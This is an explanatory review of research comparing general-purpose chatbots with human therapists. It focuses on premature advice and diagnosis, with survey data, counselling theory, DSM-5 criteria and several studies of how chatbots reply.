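# General-purpose chatbots as psychotherapists: the risks of premature advice and diagnosis

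## How do therapists decide when to advise and when to diagnose?

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational product that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to reply to whatever a person types. The best known are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). People use them to draft emails, fix code and plan holidays. A company that builds on one can steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, but the underlying product is still an everyday assistant that its makers did not design or test as a mental health treatment. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) distinguishes such chatbots from "wellness apps", which developers build specifically for stress or emotional wellbeing.

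Many people talk to a general-purpose chatbot as they would to a therapist. Therapists who read its replies often object that it offers solutions or names a disorder before it has learned enough about the person. This objection is mostly about timing, so it helps to know how therapists themselves decide when to advise and when to diagnose.

### How many people use chatbots for support

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026. It found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29 and 8% among those aged 50 and over. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI this way (30% against 14%).

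Only some of this use resembles therapy. In the same poll, 11% of adults had looked up symptoms or general information about a condition, 11% had asked for advice or coping skills, and 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion (the groups overlap). The objection about timing applies most clearly to the 9%, and not to someone who wants a list of symptoms and gets one straight away. Speed is also a large part of the appeal. Of the adults who had used AI for physical or mental health, 65% gave quick or immediate advice as a major reason. Only 42% of the mental health users later followed up with a mental health professional, so many of the rest had no clinician who could correct a bad early guess.

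Other surveys give figures from 10% to nearly a third, mainly because their respondents and questions differ. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts the share of US adults who ever use chatbots for "emotional support or advice" at 10%, but that wording leaves out people who only look up a condition. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of generative AI users had sought such help, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Because the study covered only people who already use generative AI, its figures are a poor guide to adults in general. Use among the young is growing fast. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry,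 nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and most of those who had done so said they had told nobody.

*Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* (Dolan, 2026) describes an American Psychological Association survey in which 77% of psychologists had patients who talked about using AI for mental health, 39% had patients who had tried to diagnose themselves with it, and 35% had patients who treated it as an additional provider. Only about 6% of eligible psychologists responded (1,242 of 19,727), and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

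### The order of a helping conversation

Training texts for counsellors teach roughly the same order, in which the helper finds out what is going on, helps the person make sense of it, and then works out with them what to do. Hill, Chui and Gerstenblith (2024), in *Helping Skills*, call these three stages exploration, insight and action. Gerard Egan's skilled helper model, also widely taught, moves from the current picture to the preferred picture to the way forward.

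Suppose a man tells a counsellor that he has slept badly since his promotion two months ago. A friend would suggest drinking less coffee or keeping his phone out of bed. The counsellor asks, "What are the nights like?" This is an open question, which he cannot answer with a yes or no, and a form of inquiry, which means questions that seek information or a deeper understanding of what the person means. He says that he falls asleep easily but wakes at four and goes over everything he said that day to his team, who were his friends until he became their boss.

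"You got the job," she says, "and you have less company now." This is a reflection, a reply that restates what the person said or felt without adding advice. A simple reflection stays close to the person's own words ("you wake at four and replay the day"). Hers is complex because it connects his sleeplessness to something else in his life. He thinks about it, then says he eats lunch alone now and hasn't told his wife, because she was so proud of him.

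The counsellor waits until this point to explain anything. She says that people who lie awake worrying for weeks can come to associate the bed with worry, which then keeps the waking going. This is psychoeducation, which means teaching a client about symptoms, psychological mechanisms or how a treatment works. She asks whether he would like a suggestion. When he says yes, she proposes that he tell his wife about the lunches before the weekend.

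The tip about coffee would not have harmed him and might even have helped a little, but he could easily have thanked her and gone home without mentioning the lunches. Premature advice is a suggestion or solution that comes before the helper has explored the person's situation, feelings and wishes. Its usual drawback is that it limits the conversation to the first problem the person happened to name.

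The order is flexible. The sixth edition of *Helping Skills* replaced fixed stages with a more fluid model built on goals. *Creating Parent Capacity in Cases of Selective Mutism* explains that users of Egan's model move back and forth between its steps as the client's needs change. A counsellor can therefore offer something practical in the first few minutes.

Textbooks prescribe this sequence, and some evidence suggests that skilled helpers also follow it in practice. In *Development of a scoring system for non-specialist ratings of clinical competence*, researchers set out to rate counsellors on 49 separate items and noticed that some skills appeared only after others. Counsellors interpreted a feeling, or normalised it (told the client it was understandable), only if they had explored it first, so the researchers merged the three skills into a single ordered scale. This finding describes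 what counsellors did and doesn't show whether clients do better when counsellors follow this order.

Engineers who build emotional support chatbots have borrowed Hill's framework but replaced its middle stage, insight, with comfort. The model in *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, a paper from October 2026, consists of exploration, comfort and action, and *Constructing and applying a multi-turn psychological support dialogue corpus* credits the same three stages to Hill. The second project keeps interpretation as one of six techniques, but the man's realisation that he is lonely no longer has its own stage.

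### Motivational interviewing and the righting reflex

The most explicit rules about when to give advice come from motivational interviewing, which Miller and Rollnick (2023) define in *Motivational Interviewing* as a style of conversation that aims to build up a person's "own motivation and commitment" to change. Counsellors draw out the client's own reasons for change and give advice only with permission. They use this style mainly with people who are ambivalent, such as a drinker who both wants and does not want to stop.

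Practitioners of motivational interviewing call a helper's urge to fix what seems wrong with a person right away the "righting reflex". They believe that this urge, though usually kind, backfires when the person is ambivalent, because when the helper argues for change, the client responds with objections ("yes, but I only drink at weekends") and so rehearses the case against changing.

University at Buffalo's *MI Four Tasks* (2024) tells counsellors to hold off on discussing how to reach a goal until they understand why the person wants it, to begin planning only after the person shows signs of being ready, to ask permission before offering suggestions, and to avoid supplying all the solutions themselves. *Motivational Interviewing: moving from why to how with autonomy support* recommends little action planning in the exploring phase. If an idea comes up early, the counsellor can "parking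 lot" it by telling the person they will return to it later.

Once it is time to give advice, practitioners can use a routine called ask-provide-ask, which *From Persuasion to Partnership* sets out for veterinary surgeons talking to pet owners. The practitioner asks what the client already knows or wants to know, asks permission to add something, gives the information, and then asks what the client makes of it. This takes perhaps a minute longer than plain advice. The practitioner also learns whether the client has already tried the suggestion, which is a common reason advice fails.

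The right moment to advise depends on the client's state, not just on how much time has passed. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, turned the principles of motivational interviewing into a scoring scheme for a coaching chatbot. The chatbot practises on a simulated client, a language model playing a person seeking help. The scheme first sorts the client's latest message into one of five states (engaged, ambivalent, resistant, emotional, or merely giving information) and then judges the reply. Encouraging talk of change suits an engaged client but is premature for one struggling with a difficult feeling, which the coach should acknowledge first. The scheme's list of faults includes premature planning, unsolicited advice, reassurance and parroting, so a chatbot cannot score well merely by soothing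 clients or repeating their words.

Timing also matters for the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between therapist and client and their agreement on goals and tasks. The American Psychological Association calls a strong alliance one of the most reliable predictors of successful treatment, but it may not cause that success, since clients may warm to their therapist because they are already improving. Early advice is still awkward, because a suggestion is a task, and a client can hardly agree to a task that serves goals the two have not yet discussed. Whether badly timed advice harms clients is a separate, harder question.

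### Some therapies are directive on purpose

Schools of therapy disagree about how directive a therapist should be, meaning how much to tell clients what to do rather than help them work it out. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which treats distress by changing the thoughts and habits that keep it going, is directive by design. The therapist sets an agenda with the client, teaches techniques and assigns exercises for the week. Problem-solving therapy takes the client through fixed steps: define the problem, list possible solutions, weigh them, choose one, try it and review the result. In person-centred therapy, developed by the psychologist Carl Rogers, the therapist avoids steering at all. Motivational interviewing combines the two approaches. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* divides it into a Rogerian part, which establishes rapport and settles what to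 talk about, and a technical part, which draws out reasons for change and plans it.

A cognitive behavioural therapist and a Rogerian could therefore read the same chatbot reply and mark different lines as wrong. But both need to learn something about the client before they intervene. This is true even of a directive exercise like the thought record, a common worksheet in cognitive behavioural therapy on which the client writes down a distressing thought and tests it against the evidence. A therapist who gave one to the sleepless man before hearing about his team would not know which thought he should test.

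Advice is premature only when the helper does not yet know enough to give it. A woman who has had panic attacks for years, knows what they are and asks for a breathing exercise has supplied most of what the helper needs, and answering her with three exploratory questions would be obtuse. Most therapists of every school also tell people what to do when someone's life may be at risk. The difficult cases arise when a person asks for advice outright ("should I leave him?") before the helper knows enough to give any. Therapists differ on how to handle these cases, but such a request seems to show only that the person wants advice, and their situation remains unclear.

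### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

A psychiatric diagnosis has published requirements, so we can say more exactly what information is missing. Clinicians in the United States use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. The American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition, DSM-5, in 2013 and revised the text in 2022.

The man who wakes at four might sound depressed to a quick reader, because early waking is a well-known symptom of depression and he has also withdrawn from other people. To diagnose major depressive disorder, a clinician would have to establish the following.

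- **Symptoms.** The manual lists nine: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, changes in appetite or weight, changes in sleep, visible restlessness or slowing, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble concentrating or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. The patient must have at least five, and one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. The man has so far reported one, his sleep.
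- **Duration.** The symptoms must occur together over the same two weeks, most of them nearly every day. Other disorders have other clocks: generalised anxiety disorder requires six months.
- **Impairment.** They must cause significant distress, or trouble at work, at home or with other people. Plenty of people sleep badly for a month and manage.
- **History.** If he has ever had a manic or hypomanic episode (days of abnormally high mood and energy with little need for sleep), the diagnosis is not major depressive disorder and probably belongs among the bipolar disorders. The treatment changes too, because antidepressants on their own can set off mania in some people with bipolar disorder.
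- **Other causes.** Alcohol, some medicines and an underactive thyroid can all produce much the same picture, and so can another mental disorder. A clinician asks about these and may order a blood test.

Any of these answers can show that the first impression was wrong. Premature diagnosis means naming a disorder before having enough information to support it, so "you sound depressed" would be premature here even if it later proved correct. Instead of guessing, clinicians using the manual can mark a diagnosis as provisional when they expect the patient to meet the full criteria but cannot yet confirm it, or record an "unspecified" disorder when they know too little to be exact.

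The American Psychological Association points out that professionals also draw on body language, tone, the rhythm of speech, facial expression, and biological and social circumstances, while most chatbots work mainly from text or speech. Cohen, who heads a therapy practice, argues in *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) that the quality of a chatbot's answer depends on what the user thinks to type, whereas a client in therapy need not know the right questions. The man with the promotion would have no reason to mention that ten years ago he went a week on three hours' sleep and felt marvellous, but a clinician would ask about that because the criteria require it.

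### How often clinicians agree

Clinicians who go through all of this still disagree a good deal. Before DSM-5 came out, the American Psychiatric Association tested the draft criteria in field trials at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, between four hours and two weeks apart, without knowing each other's conclusions. They interviewed as they would in ordinary practice, without the scripted questions researchers often use to increase agreement. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) published the results in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*.

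They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia, but only 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, two of the most common disorders. Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a usable estimate, the researchers rated five as very good (0.60 to 0.79), nine as good (0.40 to 0.59), six as questionable and three as unacceptable. These labels are somewhat generous compared with an older convention, which calls 0.41 to 0.60 moderate.

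If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30 of the same 100 patients at random, they would agree on about 58 of the 100. With a kappa of 0.28, they would agree on about 70. When one diagnosed depression in a patient, the other would do so only about half the time.

Clinicians disagree partly because patients may describe themselves differently a few days apart, and partly because poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating count towards both depression and generalised anxiety. A chatbot that contradicts one psychiatrist about one patient is therefore not necessarily wrong, and a study that marks chatbots against a single clinician's diagnoses builds that clinician's errors into its scores. But this disagreement does little to justify early diagnosis by chatbots. The clinicians in the field trials disagreed even after a full interview, and a chatbot that names a disorder in reply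 to a first message has only a few typed sentences to go on.

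## How do chatbot replies differ from those of licensed therapists?

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) compares how 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots replied to the same messages, which is the most direct way to check the therapists' objection.

### The same messages for both

The researchers invented two clients and wrote five or six messages for each. One client is torn between his girlfriend and his family's wishes. The other describes symptoms of depression and social anxiety and later mentions thoughts of suicide. The therapists, with 3 to 49 years of practice, saw the messages one at a time in an online form and answered each as if texting a real person. In May 2024 the researchers sent the same messages to three general-purpose chatbots (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet),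 two companion apps (Replika and Pi), and two platforms where users build their own characters (Character.ai and Chai).

Two raters then marked which interventions each reply contained, using the Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions, a catalogue of techniques from different schools of therapy. The table gives the average totals across both clients. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if therapists and chatbots did not really differ.

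| What the replies contained | Therapists | Chatbots | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for concrete detail | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.001 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 | 0.003 |
| Psychoeducation | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.02 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Praise for something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.045 |
| Sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| Naming the client's emotion | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
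| Total words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 | 0.002 |

Therapists asked for detail about twice as often as they made suggestions, whereas the chatbots made about two suggestions for each request for detail. If a strict correction were applied for testing eight kinds of intervention, only the differences in requests for detail and suggestions would remain statistically significant. These are the two differences that matter most for premature advice.

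The raters seem to have marked each reply once for suggestions, no matter how many it contained. If so, about two-thirds of the chatbots' replies and about a quarter of the therapists' included advice, and a reply with eight tips counted the same as a reply with one. The table may therefore understate how much advice the chatbots gave.

The comparison also mixes different products. The test statistics fit a comparison of the therapists with all seven chatbots, only three of which are general-purpose. Scholich and colleagues say those three behaved fairly similarly but don't give separate averages for them.

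### What the therapists made of the replies

After writing their own replies, the therapists read the conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika and commented aloud, without knowing which chatbot was which. They thought all three chatbots were good at reflection and at validation, which means telling clients that their feelings make sense. One therapist thought ChatGPT's opening reply to the man with the girlfriend sounded very similar to what a therapist would say.

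All of the therapists noticed how much advice the chatbots gave after expressing sympathy, and most saw therapy as "inquiry rather than advice". One complained that he still had no idea whether the man had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago, but Pi was already talking about love conquering all. Another explained that in some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so a client advised to reason with his parents may decide that the chatbot doesn't understand and stop talking. A third hated ChatGPT's generic reminders to relax and eat properly, which she found dismissive. The chatbots also rarely asked what the client thought of their advice, the last step of the ask-provide-ask routine.

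Some complaints were more about wording than timing. One therapist called Replika's suggestions "great" but would have turned them into questions ("have you considered...?") so that the client did some of the thinking. Another said the directive tone was typical of trainees, who want to help and so tell clients what to do. Changing the tone would not give a chatbot the information it lacked about the girlfriend.

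After two messages from the second client, Replika replied that it sounded as if the client was "experiencing symptoms of social anxiety". Half the therapists liked this phrasing because it described symptoms without telling the client that they had a disorder. The other half thought that a layperson would hear a diagnosis anyway, and that two messages were not enough to support one. Since licensed therapists can disagree about whether such a sentence is a diagnosis, the number of premature diagnoses found in chatbot replies will depend a lot on who rates them.

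The chatbots told the client what to do when therapists would have asked questions, but they became less directive when the second client began to talk about suicide. Pi wrote "please don't do that", and Replika said that there were many reasons to stick around. The therapists said they would be more directive in a crisis, asking bluntly about plans and means and telling the client to go to an emergency department. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific phone number. Gemini did so before the client had mentioned suicide, but Claude and the Character.ai chatbot took two further messages.

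The therapists sometimes ranked the general-purpose chatbot, ChatGPT, above the companion chatbots, Pi and Replika. They gave three points to the chatbot that handled a client best, two to the next and one to the last. For the man with the girlfriend, Pi got 40 points, Replika 35 and ChatGPT 27, though chance could explain the gap. Several therapists found the companions' shorter messages more human and ChatGPT's more like a textbook. For the client in crisis, ChatGPT got 38 points, Pi 28 and Replika 24.

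### Clients who could not answer

Both clients were scripted, so their next message was the same whatever the reply. A therapist who asked how long the couple had been together, for example, never found out. Therapists therefore couldn't show what their questions were for, and chatbots gained nothing from asking good ones. The conversations were also too short for the counts to show whether chatbots advise earlier than therapists or just more often, since a therapist might well have made seven suggestions by the end of an hour.

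The comments have a different weakness, which is that the therapists knew they were reading chatbots' replies and the researchers included no human replies. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which human therapists' transcripts scored much higher once readers learned who had written them. Some of the 17 therapists would probably have criticized a colleague's replies too.

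Length is probably the least informative figure in the table, because the therapists had to type their replies and the chatbots didn't. The therapists took about 20 minutes to reply to both clients, whereas a chatbot can produce 1,400 words in moments. Typing effort can't explain why the therapists mostly asked questions while the chatbots mostly gave advice, since a question is no harder to type than a suggestion.

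The averages are rough because they come from 17 therapists, seven chatbots and two invented clients. They also cover the models available in May 2024, which their makers have since replaced, and newer models may behave differently.

### GPT-4 in the therapist's role

In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) instructed language models to act as therapists, and the models still offered solutions far more often than human counsellors did. This suggests that general-purpose chatbots don't give advice simply because nobody has told them to be therapists.

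The study is now mostly of historical interest, since it covers GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Its method, which the researchers named BOLT, works in three steps:

1. **Produce replies.** The model reads part of a transcript between a human counsellor and a client and writes the next reply. In separate runs it talks to a simulated client for up to 20 turns.
2. **Label them.** A second language model checks each reply for 13 behaviours, such as reflecting emotions, asking about experiences or solving problems.
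3. **Compare them with humans.** The researchers measure how often and how early each behaviour appears, and whether the model is closer to good or bad human counselling.

GPT-4 offered problem-solving 47.6% of the time, 31.9% more often than the average human counsellor. The 31.9% seems to be in percentage points, since subtracting each model's gap from its own rate puts the human average between 14% and 20%. GPT-4 also asked fewer questions about the client's experiences (14.2 points below the human average) and emotions (9.5 points below). When clients shared negative emotions, which is when a counsellor would normally slow down, its rate of problem-solving was 18.1 points above the human average.

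BOLT gives strong evidence that GPT-4 advised too much for this style of counselling, but only modest evidence that it advised too soon. GPT-4 first attempted problem-solving only half a turn earlier than the average counsellor, though it began planning 2.6 turns earlier.

Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models often resembled low-quality therapy, a judgement that depends on how the human sessions were sorted. They used 155 high-quality and 104 low-quality sessions of motivational interviewing (MI) from public videos, which another research group had collected and sorted. Pérez-Rosas, Sun and colleagues describe the first version of this collection, with 151 sessions, in *Analyzing the Quality of Counseling Conversations*. They searched video sites for phrases such as "good MI" and "how not to do MI", then checked that each video matched its caption. Most of the videos were training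 demonstrations or role-plays by students. A session counted as low-quality if the counsellor was mainly directive, which included confronting clients, advising them without permission and failing to listen.

This makes the conclusion partly circular. If unrequested advice is part of what makes a session bad, a model that gives a lot of advice will resemble a bad counsellor. A cognitive behavioural therapist might also have sorted some of the videos differently. But the labels don't affect the comparison with human counsellors as a whole. GPT-4 offered solutions 27.3 points more often than even the low-quality counsellors, many of whom were presumably showing students what to avoid. Chiu and colleagues also found very similar results with 212 transcripts that covered other kinds of therapy.

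The labelling is a bigger problem. The researchers tested their classifier (the model that labels replies) on a few hundred remarks that two of them had labelled by hand. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true labels it found, averaged 57.7% across the 13 therapist behaviours. Random labels would have scored 14.1%, so the classifier was much better than guessing but still made many mistakes.

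Random classification errors would mostly make the difference between humans and models look smaller, but systematic errors could exaggerate it, for example if the classifier was more likely to detect problem-solving in a model's tidy prose. Such errors alone would be hard to accept as the explanation for a 30-point gap, but they could easily account for a half-turn difference in timing.

The models also did some things well. All four reflected clients' statements back to them more than the average counsellor did, whereas the bad counsellors did not. The researchers compared how often each behaviour occurred, when it first appeared and how it changed with the client's behaviour. GPT-4 was closer to good counselling on 33.7% of these comparisons and to bad counselling on 32.1%, and the rest were unclear. It is fairer to say that the models offered too many solutions and asked too few questions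 than to call their replies low-quality therapy. The researchers guessed that reinforcement learning from human feedback was the cause, but they did not test this.

### Written answers that readers preferred

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a seemingly contrary result. The researchers took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer strangers' questions about mental health, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They gave the chatbots no special instructions. 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers, and the researchers did not mention AI until everyone had finished.

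The public rated the models' answers higher on every measure: how clear, supportive, and respectful they were, whether they answered the question, and how much people liked them overall. The therapists also tended to rate the models' answers higher, even on whether they were acceptable from a professional perspective. But with so few therapists, many of their rating differences would not be statistically significant after a strict correction.

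Other studies of single written answers had similar results. Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Therapists* covers one in which ChatGPT's replies scored higher than psychotherapists' on core principles of psychotherapy. Quartz (2026) revisits a comparison of a chatbot's answers with doctors' answers on Reddit, in which health professionals preferred the chatbot's 78.6% of the time.

The therapists who worked with Wang and colleagues liked the models' answers when they did not know the source, which is evidence that therapists don't dislike everything a chatbot writes. Yet only 4% were at least somewhat likely to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice clients get in psychotherapy, and 70% were extremely unlikely to. About three-quarters of the public would rather go to a human therapist for help.

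The study provides little evidence about premature advice, though. Raters did not assess whether the writer knew enough to give the advice, and one of their criteria was whether the response "answers the question", which favours a writer who answers straight away. The therapists were also replying on a public forum to someone they had never met, and Wang and colleagues warn that the quality of such answers varies and may fall short of professional standards. The models did better than therapists' forum posts, but this does not show that they would do better than therapists in ordinary practice.

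### Whole sessions with peer counsellors

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) compared whole sessions instead. Its human counsellors were volunteers on an online platform, not licensed therapists, and each had completed 25 to 40 hours of training in cognitive behavioural techniques. Seven of these peer counsellors spent 18 months writing and revising a system prompt to make a model follow the same manual they used, and tested it on problems from their own lives.

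The researchers then took 27 public transcripts of sessions with human counsellors. They gave the clients' messages to GPT-4 with the final prompt, so that each client appeared to have a second session with a different counsellor. Three licensed clinical psychologists judged all 54 sessions without knowing which ones used GPT-4.

The psychologists found faults in both the human counsellors and GPT-4. The counsellors wandered off the subject, talked about themselves too much and missed signs of depression, and one took a break to feed a neighbour's dog. GPT-4 kept to an agenda and explained cognitive behavioural ideas well, but it rushed through the method, lectured clients and imposed solutions on them. One psychologist said that in one session GPT-4 offered a solution without first asking the client for ideas. Iftikhar and colleagues judged the humans moderately effective but inconsistent,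 and GPT-4 less effective overall.

In one session, a client who was having panic attacks mentioned a child. The human counsellor asked whether the child was a recent arrival, and learned that the client had just become a father and felt new pressure from his culture's expectations of fathers. The counsellor could then look for thoughts relevant to his situation to work on. GPT-4 received the main details but did not ask how they were connected. Its advice about panic may have been sound, but the client would have received it without anyone learning that he was a new father.

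The method disadvantaged GPT-4 in one respect, because the clients had written their messages to a human counsellor and could not respond to anything GPT-4 said. When the counsellor reacted to a longer training course with "Oh wow... 3 years??", the client explained that these three years came on top of four others. GPT-4 did not ask, so the researchers left that explanation out of its session. That seems fair, but if GPT-4 had asked a good question that the counsellor hadn't, the transcript would have contained no answer to it.

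Some of the rigidity probably came from the prompt, which told the model to follow a set sequence. The study also omits the psychologists' numerical ratings because its setup was artificial, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

### Why a single answer and a session give opposite verdicts

Suppose the man who wakes at four had posted his problem on a forum. A chatbot might sympathise, explain how worry disturbs sleep and list eight things to try, while a therapist might ask, "What are the nights like?" Most raters would prefer the chatbot's answer, and they would be right, because a question is of little use to someone who can't answer it.

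In a therapy session, he can answer the therapist's question. His answer leads to the lunches he eats alone, and it becomes clear that most of the eight tips were for a different problem. Rating a single reply shows that a question leaves the person without advice, but misses the benefit of asking it, which comes several messages later.

Quartz attributes the chatbot's advantage over the doctors to its longer answers. A long answer to a single question can look thorough and caring, but a client who gets one after every message has less room to talk. The psychologists and peer counsellors who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues counted long replies among the model's main weaknesses. In the human sessions, empathy was spread over many small remarks, such as "oh wow", that would score badly if rated alone.

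The two kinds of study also measure different things. Clarity and warmth can be judged from one message, but collaboration can only be judged over several. A model can therefore write better answers than a therapist and still run a worse session. Which result matters more depends on the user. Someone who wants a few ways to calm down before an exam needs a good answer, while the 9% of American adults who talk through personal concerns with AI are doing something closer to a therapy session.

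The fairest test would use live clients who can answer whatever the chatbot asks. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports one such study, in which 65 university students each had a 30-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. The chatbot could conduct a basic session but struggled to adapt to individual needs. GPT-4 had the same weakness in the sessions built from transcripts. The students had fairly mild problems, such as nerves about giving presentations, and the researchers excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder.

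## When do chatbots advise too early, and when do they ask too much?

GPT-4 and the other chatbots of 2024 gave a lot of advice and asked few questions. Two papers from August 2026 examine newer models. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) reports that all four models offered solutions before exploring the person's situation. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models asked far more questions than human therapists did and seldom taught clients a skill. These findings can both be true, because a chatbot can ask many questions and still advise too early.

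### Simulated clients and LLM judges

Both teams used one language model to play the client and another to score the conversations, rather than testing their models on people in distress. This puts nobody at risk and can be repeated thousands of times at low cost. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations for a single evaluation, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

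Fonseca and colleagues wrote a prompt for each simulated client, giving an age, a job, a household and a psychological profile based on standard questionnaires. For example, the prompt for a client who was supposed to cope with illness by resting described someone who would agree with staying in bed. To check whether the profiles were evident in the conversations, the researchers had a panel of four models estimate each client's traits from the conversations alone. The estimates correlated with the intended traits at 0.78, compared with 0.41 when the researchers left the profiles out of the prompts.

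The clients therefore had recognisable personalities, but they didn't necessarily behave like real people. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) chose not to use simulated clients because earlier researchers had found them too compliant. Compliance is a particular problem when studying early advice, because a simulated client may simply thank the chatbot when a real person might object that it hasn't understood.

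An LLM judge is a language model that reads a transcript and written definitions of what to look for, then labels or scores another model's replies. Researchers can trust it about as far as it agrees with human experts. To check this agreement, Baldo and colleagues had five licensed psychologists label 868 therapist remarks from 19 transcripts of human sessions. On a statistic similar to kappa, the psychologists agreed with each other at 0.63 on average and with the judge at 0.64, so the judge was about as reliable as another psychologist.

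Fonseca and colleagues used only one judge, GPT-5.4, to rate the chatbots' conduct, and no human raters. This is a reason for caution, because in their own check on the profiles, a single judge's reliability was 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the average of four judges.

### Four models and a dementia diagnosis

The seven simulated caregivers had each learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and had no family or friends to turn to. Each talked to all four models, for a total of 28 conversations of up to ten messages a side. The models had only a minimal default system prompt. The judge looked for premature problem-solving, which the researchers define as jumping to solutions, advice or plans before exploring the caregiver's situation. The talk-to-listen ratio is the number of words the model wrote for each word the caregiver wrote.

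| Model | Premature problem-solving per conversation | Talk-to-listen ratio | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 1.79 | 276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 1.88 | 354 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 313 |
| Mistral Medium | 4.29 | 3.26 | 587 |

Over seven conversations, these averages come to five instances of premature advice each for DeepSeek and Claude, seven for GPT-4.1 and 30 for Mistral. All four models share the fault, as Fonseca and colleagues conclude, but nearly two-thirds of the instances came from Mistral, and DeepSeek and Claude averaged less than one per conversation.

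Length was a more general problem. The researchers counted a reply as long if it exceeded 160 words, and 89% of the replies did. They argue that long replies are especially unhelpful in a crisis, because acute stress narrows attention and makes it harder to take in new information. In comparison, Jha and colleagues recorded 34 sessions at an addiction clinic in Bengaluru and found that patients typically spoke about 1.8 words for each word from the psychiatrist, roughly the reverse of the balance in the table.

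Judging from the ratios, the simulated caregivers wrote roughly 150 to 190 words per message, which is a lot to type on the day of such news. If they had written less, the ratios might have been even higher.

The judge found no conversation in which a model rushed past emotion by answering an emotional disclosure with a new question or a solution before acknowledging the feeling. This is consistent with the study by Scholich and colleagues, in which therapists said chatbots were good at validation. But a model can sympathize and still give advice too early, for example by acknowledging that the news is devastating and then explaining in the same reply how to arrange power of attorney.

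To check whether early advice made the caregivers feel worse, GPT-5.4 was used to estimate their stress and mood from their first two and last two messages. Stress fell a little with every model, and the four models did not differ reliably, even though Mistral gave much more premature advice. But with only seven caregivers, the study could have detected only large differences, and a simulated caregiver may sound relieved mostly because it repeats the chatbot's soothing language.

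### More questions than a therapist would ask

Baldo and colleagues work for Sword Health, a company that sells digital care, so they have a commercial interest in how well AI can conduct therapy. They sorted what therapists do into ten "moves": inquiry, shared understanding (mainly reflection and validation), interpretation, challenge, goal setting, support for change, psychoeducation, action planning, skill building, and checking how the therapy is going. They classify a remark by its function, not its grammar, so "Would a five-minute walk after dinner be a realistic first step?" counts as action planning even though it is a question. A remark can contain more than one move.

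They told Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra to act as clinicians and tested them in two ways. In one test, a model read a transcript of a human therapy session up to some point and wrote the therapist's next remark. It then read the next stretch of the transcript, including what the human therapist had said, and wrote another. In the other, the model led a whole session with a simulated client. The table shows the percentage of remarks that contained each of six moves, averaged across the models.

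| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing a human session | Models leading a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Action planning | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Skill building | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |

One client said the depression and anxiety had been severe since the marriage ended. The human therapist proposed starting with those feelings and asked if that was all right. Of the models' 16 replies, 14 only asked for more information, such as how long ago the divorce had happened. Another client agreed to return to a problem about setting pay rates at work. The therapist began an exercise, asking the client to imagine having just announced the new rates, but 16 of the models' 18 replies only asked another question.

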